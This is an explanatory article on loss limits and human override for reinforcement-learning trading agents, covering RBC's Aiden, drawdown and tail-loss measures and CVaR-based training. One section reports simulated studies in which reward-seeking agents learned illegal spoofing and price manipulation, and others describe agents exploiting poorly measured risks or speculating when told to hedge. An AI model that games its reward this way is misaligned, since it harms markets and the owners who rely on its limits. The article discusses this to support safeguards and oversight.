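# Loss limits and human override for reinforcement-learning agents that trade real money

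## How a trading agent learns and how its losses are measured

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, takes actions, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself to raise that score over time. In finance the actions are trades, and the score is usually based on profit. Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) has used an RL agent to execute clients' share orders since 2020, and researchers apply the same method to hedging options and managing portfolios. Such an agent can lose money faster than a person can react, so its owner needs loss limits and a way to enforce them when training alone doesn't keep the agent within them.

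### The learning loop

At each step, the agent observes the market and its own account, chooses an action and receives a reward. The rule that maps observations to actions is called the policy. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's internal weights to increase the sum of future rewards. *Reinforcement Learning in Financial Decision Making* (Hoque, Ferdaus and Hassan, 2025), a review of 167 articles, writes the typical financial reward as a weighted sum that adds terms for return and compliance with the rules and subtracts terms for risk and trading costs. The developer chooses how much weight each term gets.

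*A Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading* (2025) describes a simple trading agent. The agent observes a sliding window of daily market data and the state of its portfolio. For each stock, it outputs a number between −1 and 1, which the program multiplies by the largest position allowed. The agent can hold a stock, stay out, or take a short position, which gains when the price falls. Each trade costs 0.1%, which discourages constant trading for tiny gains.

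A trading agent's observations should include the state of its account as well as market data. *PPO-HRAP* (2026), a paper on a portfolio agent, points out that an agent has an incomplete description of what it controls if it cannot observe its holdings, cash and losses so far. Such an agent cannot learn to trade more carefully after a bad month.

Trial and error with real money is expensive, so developers train agents on past prices or in simulated markets. Past prices are flawed training material because they do not react to the agent's orders. A simulator can include such reactions, but only those its builder thought of.

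### Three jobs and what each can lose

In execution, a client has already decided to buy or sell, and the agent decides only how to split the order and when to send the pieces. Buying everything at once pushes the price up, an effect traders call market impact. Waiting exposes the client to price moves. The agent's loss is slippage, the difference between the expected price and the actual trade price. On 100,000 shares at $50, slippage of 0.1% costs $5,000. The client takes on the larger risk of owning the shares by choosing to buy them, and the agent adds to that risk only if a fault makes it trade more than the client ordered.

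An agent can also learn to hedge an option. A bank that sells a call option owes the buyer the amount by which the share price exceeds an agreed level, the strike, when the option expires. François, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?*, study an option on a share priced at 100, with a strike of 100 and 63 trading days to run. The seller receives 3.16 for the option but owes 30 if the share ends at 130. To offset this, the seller holds some of the shares and adjusts the number every day, and the agent learns what that number should be. The agent's loss is the hedging error, which is the payoff owed minus the value of the hedging portfolio. A badly hedged seller's potential loss is unlimited because there is no limit on how high the share price can rise.

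François and colleagues used a technique called deep hedging to train their agents on 400,000 simulated price paths. Some specialists say this is not RL, because the agent gets feedback only when the option expires and does not explicitly explore. Godin (2026), in *Is Deep Hedging Reinforcement Learning?*, replies that RL is defined by the problem it addresses and has always included methods that learn from a finished episode. Both sides agree that standard deep hedging assumes the agent's trades do not affect prices. This assumption is reasonable for a small position but doubtful for a large one, and it matters more to a risk manager than whether the method counts as RL.

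The third job is choosing what to hold. No client order or sold option fixes the size of the position, and the whole account is at risk. Losses can exceed the account if the agent borrows money or takes short positions.

### Aiden, an agent that executes real orders

RBC's capital markets arm and its research institute, RBC Borealis, built Aiden to execute orders. According to RBC Borealis, Aiden's observation has several hundred features. Some summarise the order book, the list of all waiting offers to buy and sell; others record how aggressively Aiden has traded in recent steps and how many shares it has left to trade. Its action is a level of aggressiveness, ranging from buying immediately at the asking price to doing nothing or withdrawing existing orders. Separate code turns that level into a limit order, an order with a worst acceptable price. The network never writes an order itself,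 so this code is a natural place for a check.

Aiden's reward depends on the difference between its own prices and the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), the average price of all trades in the period, weighted by trade size. Nobody knows that average until the period ends, so the feedback arrives late. To steady the learning, a second output of the network forecasts the total reward, and the training compares results with that forecast. The algorithm also clips large changes to the policy. The agent trains in a market simulated from historical trading data because an untrained agent would be dangerous in a real one.

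RBC launched Aiden for US and Canadian shares in October 2020. In the launch release, Markets Media's *RBC Capital Markets Launches AI-powered Trading Platform* (2020), the bank's executives report significantly lower slippage against VWAP in the US market and steady performance through the COVID-19 turbulence. They give no figures, and RBC sells the service. According to Hilton's *RBC's Aiden VWAP*, a second algorithm followed in 2022, and the first later went live in the UK and Europe. RBC has since used the Aiden name for a separate product, which NVIDIA describes as a research platform made of AI agents for analysts.

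Hilton, who heads a trading unit at RBC, also writes that Aiden learns from its performance during and after each trade. In such descriptions, "learning" can mean that a policy with fixed weights reacts to new data, which Aiden's network does by carrying information from one step to the next. It can also mean retraining, which changes the weights, so the policy that trades afterwards is no longer the one that passed the tests. Anyone approving an agent should find out which meaning the vendor intends.

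### Agents built on language models

A language-model agent reads market data and often news, reasons in words, and issues orders. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveys 185 studies of such systems and related tools, 80 of which tested an agent's trades in a backtest (a run on past market data), a simulation or live trading. The typical agent takes in information, consults a memory of earlier decisions, reasons, trades, and stores the outcome, in a loop that outwardly resembles the RL loop.

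An RL-trained policy learns its behaviour from thousands or millions of scored trades. Most language-model agents are instead prompted, so a general-purpose model receives instructions and data but its weights don't change. Such an agent may adapt because the record of past trades goes back into its prompt, but it has not been trained on a trading reward. Xia and colleagues also find agents whose developers trained the language model further, on examples or with RL. Some systems combine a language model with an RL-trained policy. In *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions* (2026), the language model scores the news and the policy makes the trades.

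Evidence about prompted trading agents does not carry over to agents trained with RL, or vice versa. If a prompted agent ignores a written loss limit, a bank learns little about an RL policy, which never had written instructions. A penalty that works in RL training has no counterpart in a prompt.

### Measuring the losses

Drawdown is the fall of an account from its highest value so far, as a share of that high. If an account is worth 100, then 120, then 90, then 110, its drawdown at 90 is (120 − 90) / 120, or 25%. This is also the maximum drawdown, the largest in the period. At 110 the account is 10% above its starting value but still 8.3% below its high.

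Value-at-Risk (VaR) and Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR) ignore the path and look at the spread of results. Suppose that in 100 trading days the five worst lost 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8%, and the sixth-worst lost 1.9%. The 95% VaR is 1.9%, because on 95 of the 100 days the loss was no larger than that. The 95% CVaR is the average loss on the other five days: 20 / 5, or 4%. (The naming is awkward. A 95% CVaR averages the worst 5% of outcomes.)

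With small changes to this example, one measure can look safe while another does not. In the table, "spread out" means that the account regains its old high before the next bad day.

| Five worst days | 95% VaR | 95% CVaR | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 3, 4, 8%, spread out | 1.9% | 4% | 8% |
| 2, 3, 3, 4, 8%, in a row | 1.9% | 4% | 18.6% |
| 2, 3, 3, 4, 40%, spread out | 1.9% | 10.4% | 40% |

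VaR is the same in all three rows, including the one where the account lost 40% in a day. CVaR reflects the size of that loss, but it is identical in the first two rows because it doesn't depend on the order in which losses arrive. Drawdown does depend on that order, but it describes a single path, and a short or lucky record can contain almost none.

The Sharpe ratio, the usual measure of performance, is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of returns. An account that earns 10% a year with 12% volatility, while cash pays 4%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. Strategies that make small, steady gains but occasionally suffer a huge loss can show an excellent ratio for years.

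In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) trained two policies to hedge an option, differing only in how the training estimated extreme losses. The two performed almost identically on 100,000 ordinary simulated paths. Both had a mean hedging error of −1.31 (a small profit, on a share that starts at 100), and their 95th percentiles were 6.23 and 6.11. On 3,000 paths from the most extreme 0.1% of outcomes for the option, their mean errors were 17.49 and 10.03. Such paths occur about once in a thousand, so the gap hardly affects the overall average, and a supervisor who looked only at ordinary results would have had no reason to prefer either policy.

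The agent's owner uses these measures to set two limits. The drawdown limit is the drawdown at which the agent must cut its positions or stop, and the tail-loss budget is the largest acceptable CVaR.

### Why a learned policy needs more than an ordinary trading rule

The owner of a rule such as "sell when the price falls below its 200-day average" can read it and work out what it will do at any price, even if the rule loses money, but cannot do this with a policy network. Even the small network in Pérez Mendoza and Godin's experiment, with three inputs and four layers of 56 units, has nearly 10,000 weights, none of which can be interpreted on its own. RBC built a separate tool, Aiden Insights, so that its staff could tell clients what the algorithm was doing.

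A learned policy can also exploit behaviour that its reward fails to penalise. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) put a profit-seeking RL agent into a simulated stock market with about a thousand other traders. Its reward was the gain or loss on each closed position, less a small fee per request to the exchange. Without being told to, the agent learned spoofing, the illegal practice of placing orders that the trader intends to cancel, which creates a false impression of demand. When Byrd reduced the reward whenever a detector recognised spoofing, the agent stayed profitable without it, though it earned less.

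Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, obtained a similar result. Their agent had to start and finish with no shares, so on average it could profit only by moving the price. It learned to do so from limited data when volatility was moderate, but failed when volatility was high. Both studies used simulated markets, and the second market was built so that manipulation could be profitable. The results therefore show what strategies reward-seeking can find, but not how often agents would find them on a real exchange.

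An incomplete objective can also produce unwanted behaviour that is legal. François and colleagues trained hedging agents to minimise CVaR at different levels. At 85% and above, the agents' positions closely followed the textbook hedge. At 50% and below, CVaR averages over at least the worst half of outcomes, so minimising it rewards gains as well as penalising losses. The positions at these levels were almost unrelated to the textbook hedge. The agents had "mostly abandoned" hedging and were speculating, with high average profits and a thick tail of extreme losses.

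Another problem is distribution shift, a difference between the market that supplied the training data and the market in which the agent trades. A network produces an output for any input, even one unlike anything in its training data, and nobody has tested what it will do in those cases. The news-reading system described above was trained on data from 2013 to 2018, which include no pandemic crash. François and colleagues' simulated paths hold interest rates constant, so their agents were not trained on any rate rises. Hoque and colleagues count such changes among the main obstacles to using RL in finance, since regulation, technology and the behaviour of other traders keep changing the market.

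### Where a limit can sit

A developer can discourage losses during training by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows with drawdown. *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions* uses a squared term, so the penalty for a 20% drawdown is four times that for a 10% one. The agent may still accept the drawdown if the expected profit outweighs the penalty. A limit built into the network is firmer. Pérez Mendoza and Godin cap how much their agent can borrow, which prevents it from doubling its position after each loss to win the money back. A prompted agent has no trading reward to adjust, so the nearest equivalent is a sentence in its instructions.

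Code between the policy and the market can also enforce a limit by rejecting or shrinking any order that would breach it. This works whatever the policy has learned, as long as the agent has no other route to the market. It does not protect against losses on positions the agent already holds when the price jumps overnight.

Finally, control can rest with people, who can stop an agent for reasons that no one thought to write into code. They react more slowly than a trading system, and they need to be watching, with the authority to act and a switch that works.

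## Setting the drawdown limit and the tail-loss budget

Penalties, order checks and human supervisors all need a numerical threshold. For example, the owner of a $10 million account with annual volatility of 10% might set a drawdown limit of 15%. If the account's high is $10 million, the agent must stop at $8.5 million. Whether 15% is sensible depends on how often a sound agent would lose that much through bad luck.

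### How often a sound agent reaches the limit

The simplest useful model treats the logarithm of the account's value as Brownian motion, a continuous random walk with an average growth rate m (the drift) and a volatility s. Landriault, Li and Zhang (2014), in *On the Frequency of Drawdowns for Brownian Motion Processes*, give the average time T until such a process first falls by an amount a from its high:

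T = (s² / 2m²)(e^k − 1 − k), where k = 2ma / s²

At zero drift, T becomes a² / s². The ratio m/s is close enough to the Sharpe ratio to use in its place. For example, if m and s are both 0.1, the Sharpe ratio is about 1. If a is 0.15, then k is 3 and T is 0.5 × (20.1 − 4), or about 8 years. The same model gives the chance of a stop within a fixed period, but that takes a numerical calculation.

| Sharpe ratio | Average time to the limit | Chance within 1 year | Chance within 3 years |
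|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 years | 7% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 4 years | 15% | 52% |
| 0 | 2.25 years | 27% | 75% |
| −1 | 1 year | 60% | 98% |

(Strictly, a 15% fall in value is a fall of 0.1625 in the logarithm, which lengthens the first three averages to 10.8, 4.9 and 2.6 years. The shorter figures are safer for planning, because real returns often produce deeper drawdowns than the model.)

For a given Sharpe ratio, the average time before the agent hits the drawdown limit depends only on the ratio of the limit to the volatility, which is 1.5 here. At a Sharpe ratio of 1, raising that ratio to 2 lengthens the average time from 8 years to 25. The owner can do that by accepting a 20% drawdown or by making the agent trade at 7.5% volatility. Setting a limit without also setting the size of the positions therefore does little to control how soon the agent hits it.

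### A cap on losses, but a weak test of the agent

The limit stops an agent with no edge (a Sharpe ratio of 0) after 2.25 years on average, but a quarter of these agents are still trading after three years. It also stops 29% of agents with a Sharpe ratio of 1 within three years. If an owner initially thinks the two Sharpe ratios are equally likely, a stop in the first three years should raise their estimate of the probability that the agent has no edge to only 72%.

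Rej, Seager and Bouchaud (2017), in *You are in a drawdown. When should you start worrying?*, calculated how deep and how long a drawdown a healthy strategy may be in at the end of ten years. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of S has a 5% chance of being in a drawdown deeper than 1.5/S times its annual volatility, and a 5% chance of being in one that has lasted longer than about 2.14/S² years. For the $10 million account at a Sharpe ratio of 1, those thresholds are 15% and just over two years. The 5% chances apply to a single check at the end of the ten years, whereas a stop rule applied every day will, given enough years, stop almost any agent.

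Rej and colleagues give three possible explanations for a deep drawdown: bad luck, an overestimated Sharpe ratio, or a model that understates drawdowns. Their test cannot distinguish between the first two, but they still recommend it as a precaution. They think managers and investors usually expect drawdowns to be shallower and shorter than they are.

van Hemert, Ganz and colleagues (2020), in *Drawdowns*, are more favourable to such rules, which they find particularly useful for spotting managers who have lost their ability to outperform. The two positions are compatible if the threshold changes over time, an approach that LeCompte highlights in a summary of their paper. Landolfi (2026), in *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion*, simulated the maximum drawdown that one sound strategy in ten will exceed. For this account at a Sharpe ratio of 1, it is 13.2% after one year, 16.8% after two,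 18.9% after three and 21.6% after five. A line that rises in this way keeps the rate of false alarms constant and suits a review of the agent's skill. The 15% limit protects the money and should stay where it is. (How long it takes to detect a failing agent by better methods is a matter for live monitoring.)

### What autocorrelation and jumps change

Unlike changes in Brownian motion, real trading profits can be autocorrelated, because positions last for days and gains or losses then arrive in runs. Analysts usually annualize daily volatility by multiplying it by the square root of the number of trading days in a year, which is correct only if daily returns are uncorrelated. Newedge's *It's the autocorrelation, stupid* attributes biased estimates to this rule, since equity returns tend to be positively autocorrelated and those of managed-futures funds negatively.

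Even a small correlation between daily returns shortens the expected time to the limit. If each day's return has a correlation of 0.1 with the previous day's, and the effect fades geometrically, the long-run variance is 1.1/0.9 times what you would get by scaling up the daily variance. This raises the account's annual volatility to 11.1% and cuts the average time to the limit at a Sharpe ratio of 1 from 8 years to 5. Landolfi found that when the correlation fades much more slowly, the one-in-ten drawdown over three years could double at the same daily volatility. Almost all of the increase came from the failure of the square-root rule. Three years of daily data are too few to measure such slow-fading correlation well, so Landolfi suggests trying several values as a stress test.

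The model also fails when prices jump. It assumes a continuous Brownian path, so the drawdown is exactly 15% when the agent stops. A real account can be down 14% at the close, lose 5% overnight and open down 18.3%. If 15% is the most the owner can bear and a 5% gap is plausible, the agent must stop at 10.5%. The drawback is that, at a Sharpe ratio of 1, the account reaches this tighter trigger every 2.5 years on average.

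Drawdowns also depend on how the agent earns its returns. Landolfi compared strategies with a Sharpe ratio of 1 and equal volatility over three years. One group had many small gains and rare severe losses, as a seller of options does. In this account's terms, its median drawdown was shallower than under Brownian motion (10.5% against 11.6%), but the drawdown exceeded one time in ten was deeper (24.8% against 18.8%). At a Sharpe ratio of 2, the gap in the one-in-ten drawdown widened, with 22.1% against 12.8%. If the agent has learned to earn money this way, a high Sharpe ratio is therefore a poor reason to expect it to stay within a 15% limit.

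The owner also never knows the strategy's true Sharpe ratio. For an estimate of 1 based on three years of data, Landolfi puts the standard error at about 0.7, so the true value could easily be 0.3 or 1.7. Allowing for this uncertainty raises the one-in-ten drawdown to 23.2%.

For an agent with a decent record, the bootstrap avoids most of these assumptions. The analyst cuts the daily returns into blocks long enough to preserve runs of losses, draws blocks at random to build thousands of artificial three-year histories, and counts how many have a drawdown of more than 15%. This method cannot produce a day worse than the worst in the data, so Landolfi advises also fitting a statistical model and reporting the gap between the two answers.

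### Setting the tail-loss budget

A drawdown limit takes effect after losses occur, while the tail-loss budget restricts positions beforehand by capping the average loss on the worst days.

The account's daily volatility is 10% divided by the square root of 252 trading days, or 0.63%, which is $63,000. If daily returns are normally distributed, the average loss on the worst 1% of days (the 99% CVaR) is 2.67 standard deviations, or $168,000. If they follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same volatility, extreme days are much more common, and the 99% CVaR is 4.04 standard deviations, or $255,000. The 99% VaR differs much less, at $147,000 for the normal distribution and $165,000 for the Student t.

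The larger CVaR is more realistic for an agent that trades shares. In *Why risk is so hard to measure*, Danielsson and Zhou (2017) estimated an average tail index of 3.31 for US stocks. A lower index means heavier tails, and for a Student t distribution the index equals the degrees of freedom.

Estimating CVaR from the account's own record is hard, because 500 days of data contain only five days in the worst 1%. Suppose those five losses average $255,000 and the smallest is $170,000. A single day's loss of $600,000 would replace the smallest and raise the estimate by a third, to $341,000.

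Danielsson and Zhou measured the error in CVaR estimates by drawing 20 million artificial samples from distributions whose true CVaR they knew. With a tail index of 2.5 and 300 days of data, 99% of the estimates of the 99% CVaR lay between 0.42 and 3.42 times the true value. Four years of data narrowed the range to 0.59 to 2.27, and even 50 years left it at 0.84 to 1.31. If the true CVaR is $255,000, the four-year range runs from about $150,000 to $580,000. With a tail index of 5, the four-year range was only 0.75 to 1.40, but an owner with four years of data can't be sure which tail index fits the agent's losses.

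One remedy is to estimate a milder loss and scale it up. The 90% CVaR is estimated from 50 of the 500 days. Under the same Student t distribution it is $106,000, and the standard approximation for heavy tails multiplies it by the cube root of 10 to reach the 99% level. The result, $228,000, is about a tenth too low, but a known bias of that size is preferable to a possible error of a factor of two. However, the approximation uses the cube root because the tail index is 3. An owner who wrongly assumed an index of 5 would take the fifth root and get only $168,000.

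Comparing the budget with a cautious upper bound instead of the best estimate also helps, as *Controlling Tail Risk Measures with Estimation Error* proposes. For VaR, the owner might choose a bound that has a 0.5% chance of lying below the true 99.5% VaR. The probability of a loss beyond the bound is then at most 1%, including estimation error. The bound must allow for heavy tails. *Optimal nonparametric estimation of the expected shortfall risk* (2024) shows that the most favourable error formula holds only when tails are about as thin as the normal distribution's.

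The tail-loss budget should fit the drawdown limit. Six average bad days in a row, at $255,000 each, would use up the $1.5 million the limit allows. If the owner wants room for seven or eight and sets the budget at $200,000, the agent stays within it when returns are normal but exceeds it under the heavier tail. Cutting positions by about a fifth would bring the agent within budget. It would also lower volatility to 7.9% and, at a Sharpe ratio of 1, lengthen the average time to reach the drawdown limit from 8 years to 20. Keeping the original positions and accepting a 20% drawdown instead would lengthen it to 25 years but put another $500,000 at risk.

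Limiting a measure of risk also creates an incentive to take the risks it measures worst. Danielsson and Zhou show that when supervisors check a bank's VaR by counting breaches over 250 days, a bank with a heavier-tailed portfolio can understate its risk by more and still pass. They consider CVaR harder to manipulate. An RL agent can learn to take poorly measured risks without any intention to cheat, because training rewards whatever earns money within the measured limit. A separate cap on position size helps because it does not depend on an estimate of the tail.

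### Conditional drawdown-at-risk

Chekhlov, Uryasev and Zabarankin (2004), in *Portfolio optimization with drawdown constraints*, applied CVaR's averaging to drawdowns and called the result conditional drawdown-at-risk (CDaR). To calculate the 90% CDaR, the analyst records how far the account is below its high to date on each day and averages the largest 10% of those figures. The 0% CDaR is the average drawdown, and CDaR approaches the maximum drawdown as the percentage approaches 100%.

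Suppose one agent falls 15% below its high and recovers within a week, with daily drawdowns of 15, 12, 9, 6 and 3%, and is 2% below its high on its other bad days. A second agent stays 14% below its high for months. The first agent has a slightly worse maximum drawdown. Over 250 days, the 90% CDaR is the average of the 25 largest daily drawdowns, which is 3.4% for the first agent and 14% for the second.

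CDaR is the better measure for comparing agents on a single backtest, where one unlucky week can determine the maximum drawdown. It is also easier to optimise. Slides from IAQF, a quantitative-finance association, based on later work by Chekhlov and colleagues, show that a CDaR limit turns portfolio choice into a problem that standard software solves efficiently. Their example uses the daily results of 32 trading strategies over 12 years and an account of $20 million. With a maximum drawdown of 4%, the best portfolio returned 25%. Allowing 10% raised the return to 67.7%, but going from 10% to 17% added only about 15 percentage points. These returns are overstated because the portfolios were optimised on the same data, but an owner can plot an agent's return against its drawdown limit in the same way to see where a looser limit adds little return.

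Maximum drawdown remains the right basis for a stop because the owner's tolerance is for the worst loss, not an average. CDaR also rests on less data than the number of days suggests, because 25 bad days in a row are still one episode. An analyst with many simulated histories can use a third measure, conditional expected drawdown (Goldberg and Mahmoud, *Drawdown*, 2014), which takes the maximum drawdown from each history and averages the largest of these maximums.

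Better measurement doesn't guarantee better results. *Portfolio Management with Drawdown-Based Measures* (Molyboga and L'Ahelec, 2016) tested several drawdown-based ways of dividing money among managed-futures funds, using 613 live and 1,384 defunct funds. The best did not consistently beat giving each fund an equal share of the volatility.

### Which high, and which losses

A 15% drawdown limit is stricter if the account's value is measured continuously rather than only at the close. Continuous measurement catches a plunge at noon that recovers by the close, and it finds higher peaks and lower troughs. For an account with 0.63% daily volatility and no jumps, this deepens the typical drawdown by roughly 0.7 percentage points. However, a single wrong price can also create a false peak and trigger a needless stop. A reasonable compromise is to take the peak from closing values and compare the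 current value with it throughout the day.

The drawdown calculation must include open positions, valued at prices the agent could get. If it counts only closed trades, an agent can stay within the limit by never closing a losing position, and a reward based on closed trades encourages this. The calculation must also adjust the account's high for deposits and withdrawals. Otherwise, withdrawing $1 million from an account at its $10 million high will look like a 10% drawdown.

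The owner must also decide whether to reset the high after a stop. Landriault and colleagues distinguish between counting a new drawdown only after the account has regained its old high and measuring it afresh from the current value. If the high is reset at each restart, the agent can lose 15% again, and three such losses take 38.6% of the money. A restart should therefore need a person's approval, and a second limit should be measured from the original capital.

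### Warning and stop levels

Most firms want a warning before a loss limit stops trading. The IAQF slides describe accounts with a warning at a 15% drawdown, a shutdown at 20%, and a maximum of one year below the previous high. eFinancialCareers, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes tighter limits for human traders at the hedge fund Millennium, where a manager with $1 billion loses half the capital after a $50 million loss (5%) and probably the job at $75 million (7.5%). Its rival Citadel has no strict stop-loss rule, according to eFinancialCareers' *Hedge fund Millennium spells out why zombie portfolio managers exist*.

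If the warning is set at a 10% drawdown, the $10 million account would reach it after an average of 2.2 years with a Sharpe ratio of 1, and one year with a Sharpe ratio of 0. The chance of then hitting the 15% stop before making a new high is about one third at a Sharpe ratio of 1, one half at 0.5, and two thirds at 0. A warning is therefore a good time to examine the agent's orders and data, but too early to conclude that the agent is broken. Some owners also cut positions at the warning instead of waiting for the stop.

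A firm with several agents also needs a limit on their combined loss. Ten such accounts with unrelated trades have a joint volatility of 3.2%, so a firm-wide limit of 5% is about as loose, relative to volatility, as a 15% limit on one account. If the agents hold similar positions, the firm can lose close to 15% before the individual limits stop them all. Bloomberg's *BlueCrest Millennium pods faced quick closure after turmoil* (2024) describes a common shock among human traders in early August 2024, when investors unwound trades financed with cheap yen and at least six traders at three firms had their positions liquidated or their teams shut.

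### False stops and late stops

A tighter limit reduces losses from bad agents but stops sound ones more often. At a Sharpe ratio of 1, the expected profit on the $10 million account is about $1 million a year, so a needless three-month suspension forfeits about $250,000, plus the cost of selling and rebuying the positions. If ten sound agents each reach their limit once every 8 years on average, one of them will be stopped needlessly about every ten months.

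Firms tend to underestimate how often a drawdown limit will dismiss a skilled manager. Bailey and López de Prado, in *Stop-outs under serial correlation and the triple penance rule*, calculate that firms which wrongly assume that returns are independent and normally distributed dismiss up to three times as many skilled managers as they intended. Varma, in *The Stop-Loss That Stops Gains*, reports that mechanical drawdown rules rarely helped across dozens of exchange-traded funds over nearly three decades. But a fund that tracks a market cannot lose its skill or develop a software fault, so his result is weak evidence about the benefit of stopping a broken agent.

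A late stop costs more when the agent is losing money. At a Sharpe ratio of −1, the account takes a year on average to reach the 15% drawdown limit. A 10% limit shortens that to about seven months, but it also falsely stops an agent with a Sharpe ratio of 1 after an average of 2.2 years instead of 8. The tighter limit is worth the extra false stops for an owner who could not replace the lost $1.5 million. Other owners are better off keeping the 15% limit and checking by some means other than drawdown whether the agent still works.

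## Training the agent to avoid large losses

Ordinary RL maximises average reward, so developers who want an agent that rarely reaches its loss limits usually add conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst outcomes, to the training objective. They either minimise it or set it as a constraint the policy must satisfy. These methods don't apply to a language-model agent that is prompted rather than trained to trade.

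### From CVaR to a policy update

Sorting the losses and averaging the worst of them measures CVaR, but training needs an expression it can reduce in small steps. Rockafellar and Uryasev supplied one in 2000, and Wu, Lei and Huang (2026), in *Adaptive Finite-Budget Training for CVaR Risk-Aware Q-Learning*, use it to train an agent that trades Bitcoin:

CVaR = min over c of { c + E[max(L − c, 0)] / (1 − α) }

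The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the smallest value of c + E[max(L − c, 0)] / (1 − α) over all thresholds c, where L is the loss, E is the average over all outcomes, and α is the confidence level. For example, suppose the five worst losses in the 100 trading days were 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8%, and α is 95%. If c is 3%, two days exceed it, by 1 and 5 percentage points. The average excess over all 100 days is 0.06 points, which becomes 1.2 when divided by 0.05, and adding c gives 4.2%. The result is 4% if c is 2%, and at least 4.18% if c is 1%. The minimum, 4%, is the CVaR, and the threshold that produces it, 2%, is the value at risk (VaR).

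The program can learn c during training. At α = 95%, c rises by 19 small steps whenever a loss exceeds it and falls by one step otherwise, so it settles at the level that one loss in 20 exceeds. Wu and colleagues warn that errors in c matter a great deal. For a loss above the threshold, the expression in braces equals 20L − 19c, so any error in c produces an error 19 times as large in that sample's estimate.

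To update the policy, the developer runs N episodes, each a complete trading period such as three months, and sets c to the VaR of their losses. The change in the weights is proportional to

−(1 / ((1 − α)N)) × Σ (L − c) × G, summed over episodes with L > c

G is the change in the weights that would make the actions taken in that episode more likely. The minus sign reverses this change, so the policy becomes less likely to repeat those actions, and the largest losses have the most effect. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) points out the drawback that the update discards 19 of every 20 episodes at α = 95%. With 1,000 episodes, it uses 50 at α = 95% and only 10 at 99%. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the same effective sample size, N times the tail share, for a limit on CVaR.

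An update that leaves out good episodes also leaves out any better strategy the agent tried in them. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this blindness to success and proves that it can stop the policy from improving when the tail is flat. If the worst 5% of episodes all lose the same amount, each loss L equals the cutoff c, so L − c is zero and the update vanishes. A loss limit inside the simulator can cause this. Suppose the simulator ends an episode when its loss reaches 15%, and an untrained policy reaches that limit in 30% of episodes. The worst 5% then all have the same loss, and the policy cannot improve. It is safer to leave the limit out of the simulator until the policy rarely loses that much.

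Developers can use more of the data by starting with the average reward and shifting gradually towards CVaR, although Mead and colleagues warn that the policy may get stuck in a strategy that is good only on average. They can also sample high-risk scenarios more often, as *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) describes.

Mead and colleagues' method trains on every episode but counts any return above a cap as equal to the cap. They prove that, with the right cap, the policy with the highest average capped return is also the best for CVaR. One of their tests is a game of six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. Betting everything each time maximises the average return but loses everything in 74% of games. With the cap, a huge win counts no more than a decent one, so the agent has less reason to bet everything. Their method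 beat standard CVaR training in games, mazes and a driving task, but they did not test it on trading.

*OrderGrad* (Parmas, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead ranks the returns within small groups and puts weight on the lowest ones. Larger groups approximate conditional value at risk (CVaR) more closely but make the updates noisier.

### Critics that learn the whole distribution

The update above can run only after episodes finish. Many RL systems also train a critic, a second network that forecasts future reward and learns from every step. An ordinary critic forecasts the average future reward, while a distributional critic forecasts a set of quantiles, which are levels that the reward falls below with a stated probability.

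With 100 quantiles, the critic's outputs estimate the quantiles of the return at 0.5%, 1.5%, and so on up to 99.5%. Training adjusts each output with the same kind of asymmetric update as c. For example, the 4.5% output moves down by 0.955 of a step when the outcome is below it and up by 0.045 of a step otherwise. The 95% CVaR is the average of the five lowest outputs, with the sign reversed to turn returns into losses.

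*Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) uses such a critic to train agents on a weighted average of all the quantiles. A developer can put all the weight on the worst outcomes, which gives CVaR, or keep some on the average. Moghimi and Ku acknowledge that the lowest quantiles are the least accurate, because few samples fall there, and suggest that this noise explains why risk-sensitive training sometimes made results worse in their robotics tests. A critic uses data more efficiently than the episode-by-episode update, but it still has few large losses to learn from.

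### Plans the agent later abandons

*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) shows what goes wrong when an agent takes the shortcut of using the critic to choose the action with the best CVaR at every step. The paper's example can be restated as a trade that has a 90% chance of gaining 2. In the other 10% of cases, the agent must decide again. It can close the trade for 0, or hold on, with a 90% chance of gaining 1 and a 10% chance of losing 2.

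Suppose the agent maximizes the average over the worst 10% of outcomes. At the start, a plan to hold on gives a 1% chance of −2 and a 9% chance of 1, which average 0.7. A plan to close gives 0, so the agent plans to hold on. But once the trade has gone badly, the worst 10% of outcomes from holding on are all −2, so the agent closes for 0 instead. This reduces the owner's worst-case average, as measured at the start, from 0.7 to 0.

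*Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) defines a time-consistent policy as one whose remaining steps are still optimal at every later stage, given what has happened so far. Static CVaR, which measures the total result of an episode, fails this test. An agent can still follow the original plan if its observation includes its gains and losses so far, as in the systems of Mead and colleagues and of Moghimi and Ku. (One established way of computing static CVaR step by step is unreliable, and *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) examines why.)

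In the example, all the outcomes still possible after the bad start belong to the original worst 10%, so an agent following the plan should now maximise their plain average. This makes it indifferent to risk just after a loss. Moghimi and Ku describe a related effect, in which the agent becomes more cautious after a run of gains. An owner with a drawdown limit usually wants more caution after losses, so an agent trained on static CVaR needs a separate rule that reduces its positions as losses mount.

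Nested CVaR, also called iterated CVaR, is time-consistent. It takes the CVaR of the last step, then the CVaR of that result one step earlier, and so on back to the start. But applying CVaR at every step compounds the agent's caution. In another of Gagne and Dayan's examples, a nested agent accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid a very small chance of losing 5. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) adds that nested risk is harder to interpret, and an owner could not easily compare it with a budget in dollars.

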